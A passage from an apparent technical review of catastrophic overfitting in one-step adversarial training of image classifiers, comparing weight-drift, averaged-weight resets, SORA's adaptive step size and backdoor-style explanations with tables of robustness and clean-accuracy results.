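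Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, w̄ + a(w − w̄) with a from 0 to 1, and recomputed the training attack at each point. Along the paths to collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69–77%, with the steepest drop beginning at a = 0.6–0.8. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the end. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

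The loss may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to other classes. If the smoothing is spread over all ten classes, the correct one gets 0.64 and the loss cannot fall below about 1.44. A network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change is about 0.14, or a sixth of the range between guessing and a perfect fit.

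The averaged weights would also survive almost any sudden failure. The collapse took 75 batches, and the weights from those batches made up only 3.7% of the average by the end of it. The average's later behaviour is more informative. In the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the FastAT benchmark, the average stayed robust to the end in seven and collapsed in the other four, 6 to 24 epochs after the unaveraged weights did. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine collapsed runs.

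Pan's theory treats the harmful movement as accumulated noise, which would largely cancel in an average. The theory explains why nothing restores the weights, but noise alone would be unlikely to produce such consistent timing in plain FGSM training, where all three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Pan accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction but does not identify its source.

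His batch-by-batch measurements also help explain how a collapsed model could score 86% on a three-step PGD test. During the collapse, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so one-step and longer attacks were moving in unrelated directions. The test's three steps of 2/255 could move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where the attack began. That is close to the perturbation sizes at which *SORA* finds collapsed networks most accurate under FGSM. A short test attack may therefore overstate robustness by stopping at a perturbation size where the model performs well.

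### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights have not followed the drift, copying them back should repair the network. Pan checks PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights when it falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. This accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points in 600 epochs of healthy training, but it fell by at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse.

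The method adds resets to a stronger form of one-step training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets, where AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%. But only one of the four runs with resets available triggered one, so the evidence that resets work comes from a single run.

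Other experiments with that seed support the view that the reset saves the run, provided it comes early enough. With the 8-point threshold, the run finished at 50.61%. A 10-point threshold triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average already included some of the damage, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 49.99%.

Resetting the network to its averaged weights doesn't fix plain FGSM training. When the weights drift steadily in one direction, their average follows, lagging by about 2,000 batches, or five epochs, at Pan's setting. The average then loses robustness too, and each reset returns the network to a worse starting point. With resets, plain FGSM training reached 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% from keeping the best averaged checkpoint. When Pan removed the cap on resets, 68 occurred in 100 epochs.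 Training that continuously pulled the weights towards their average ended at 0.00%.

The weight-drift explanation isn't specific to the L-infinity norm, but Pan tested it only with that norm and at one radius. L1 training with ten-step SLIDE would be a good next test because its collapse is sudden and well documented. One-step L0 training is less promising because clean accuracy fluctuates throughout, and there may be no lasting robust state for the average to preserve. Zhong and colleagues found that the L0 loss curves sharply as the weights change, but this doesn't rule out drift because a loss can be flat in one direction and steep in others.

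### Fixed sizes and directions

The remaining explanation is epsilon overfitting, which *SORA* attributes to training perturbations with a fixed size and little variety. The table compares two networks at several test radii, one trained with FGSM at 8/255 and the other with SORA, the paper's own method.

| Test radius | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | SORA-trained, under FGSM | SORA-trained, under PGD |
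|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% | 68.97% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% | 43.97% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.40% | 28.45% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 32.92% | 14.17% |

The FGSM-trained network is 53 points more accurate under an attack of size 5/255 than under one of size 3/255, even though a larger attack should do more damage, as it does to the SORA-trained network.

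SORA adapts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the attack, p its sign vector and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. The method computes

$$v = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\!\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

If the gradient doesn't change during the step, v is 1 and SORA uses its maximum step size, 2ε. At ε = 8/255, it shortens the step once v drops below about 0.68. When v is 0.5, the step size α* is 0.04, or about 10/255. Each coordinate then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*. The adjustment adds almost no computation because the weight update already requires most of the computation for g′, and SORA uses a running average of v from earlier batches.

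An ablation on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which many fast methods fail, separates the contributions of adaptation and variety.

| Version of SORA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.69% | 45.56% |
| Without random step lengths | 85.67% | 45.35% |
| With a clamp on the step size | 86.82% | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step size | 89.93% | 17.23% |

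Random step lengths contributed only 0.2 points, and without adaptation they prevented little of the damage. This is much stronger evidence for matching the step to the curvature than for simply varying it. CIFAR-10 may be different, since SORA almost always selected the maximum step there and still avoided collapse, possibly because of the random lengths or the random start.

The results also depend on the settings. The paper recommends one set of values for every dataset, but chose two of them using PathMNIST. Raising the numerator in the formula from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 19.90%.

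Results from other settings count against a lack of variety in the perturbations as a general cause. Ten-step L-infinity training stays robust even when every example lies at a corner of the allowed box. In L1 training, SLIDE collapsed with a fixed 1% of the coordinates but not with a fixed 5%. Under an L0 limit, shrinking the one-step perturbation exposed few of the errors that a strong attack finds, so the pattern in the table above hardly appears there. Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations within a class resemble one another less than PGD perturbations do. They still attribute catastrophic overfitting to the limited directions of a one-step attack, because the network's predictions on FGSM examples are more uniform. But uniform predictions don't show that the perturbations lack variety.

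### Does clean accuracy rise or fall?

He et al. cite low clean accuracy after collapse, especially at 16/255, as evidence that the network makes little use of the images. Pan saw clean accuracy rise and thinks the FGSM perturbation has become harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. The table compares clean accuracy in collapsed and robust networks. The robust network is an earlier checkpoint from the same run in the first and fourth rows, and a network trained with a different method in the others.

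| Setting | Robust network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, 8/255 | 73% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD and FGSM, 8/255 | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD and FGSM, 16/255 | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with random start, 16/255 | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| PathMNIST, SORA and FGSM, 8/255 | 84.9% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet-100, SORA and FGSM, 8/255 | 57.3% | 16.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the disagreement comes largely from the choice of comparison. A collapsed network's 76.3% at 16/255 is lower than the 85.6% at 8/255, but higher than the 68.0% from PGD training at the same radius. The rise in the fourth row is probably exaggerated, because Zhao and colleagues compare the run's last checkpoint with its most robust one, which had probably had less training.

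The last two rows show a real deficit in clean accuracy, although *SORA* states that collapse doesn't reduce it. Under the backdoor account, the network may neglect the picture when the perturbation is a strong signal relative to it, as happens with unlearnable data. Alternatively, these networks may have learned the task poorly. The random-label test could distinguish the two explanations, since a network that depends on the perturbation should follow the random labels.

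### Rival causes or different levels?

The accounts largely describe different parts of the same process. Self-fitting and the backdoor account concern the information in the perturbation and the parts of the network that recognise it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain what in the data encourages catastrophic overfitting, Pan describes how the weights change during training, and *SORA* identifies the weakness of the attack. All five could be true of one training run, but they conflict on some specific points.

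One such point is whether perturbations become meaningless after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say they do, because the perturbations stop lining up with the added patterns even though the network relies on those patterns. The random-label test contradicts this if "meaningless" means uninformative, but a perturbation can resemble nothing in the images and still contain a signal that the network recognises. The two groups also agree that this signal is probably high-frequency, because perturbations shift towards high frequencies after collapse and the channels that dominate the response to them pick out high frequencies.

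It is also unclear whether the damage is confined to a small part of the network. Removing one channel destroys FGSM accuracy, but Pan could not undo the collapse by repairing a limited set of weights. When he restored the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most to their healthy values, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The network may therefore recognize the perturbation using very few channels, while the loss of robustness is spread throughout the network. That would also explain why pruning leaves it vulnerable to PGD.

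The hardest question is which change comes first. Pan found that the FGSM and PGD directions separated gradually over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. In experiments by He and colleagues, random-label accuracy kept rising for epochs after the fall. This order suggests that the loss first becomes too curved for the training attack and the network learns to exploit the perturbation later. But He and colleagues tested only once per epoch, too rarely to detect an early rise. Running the random-label test every 25 batches through a collapse would show whether self-fitting starts before the attack directions separate, as it must if it causes the collapse.
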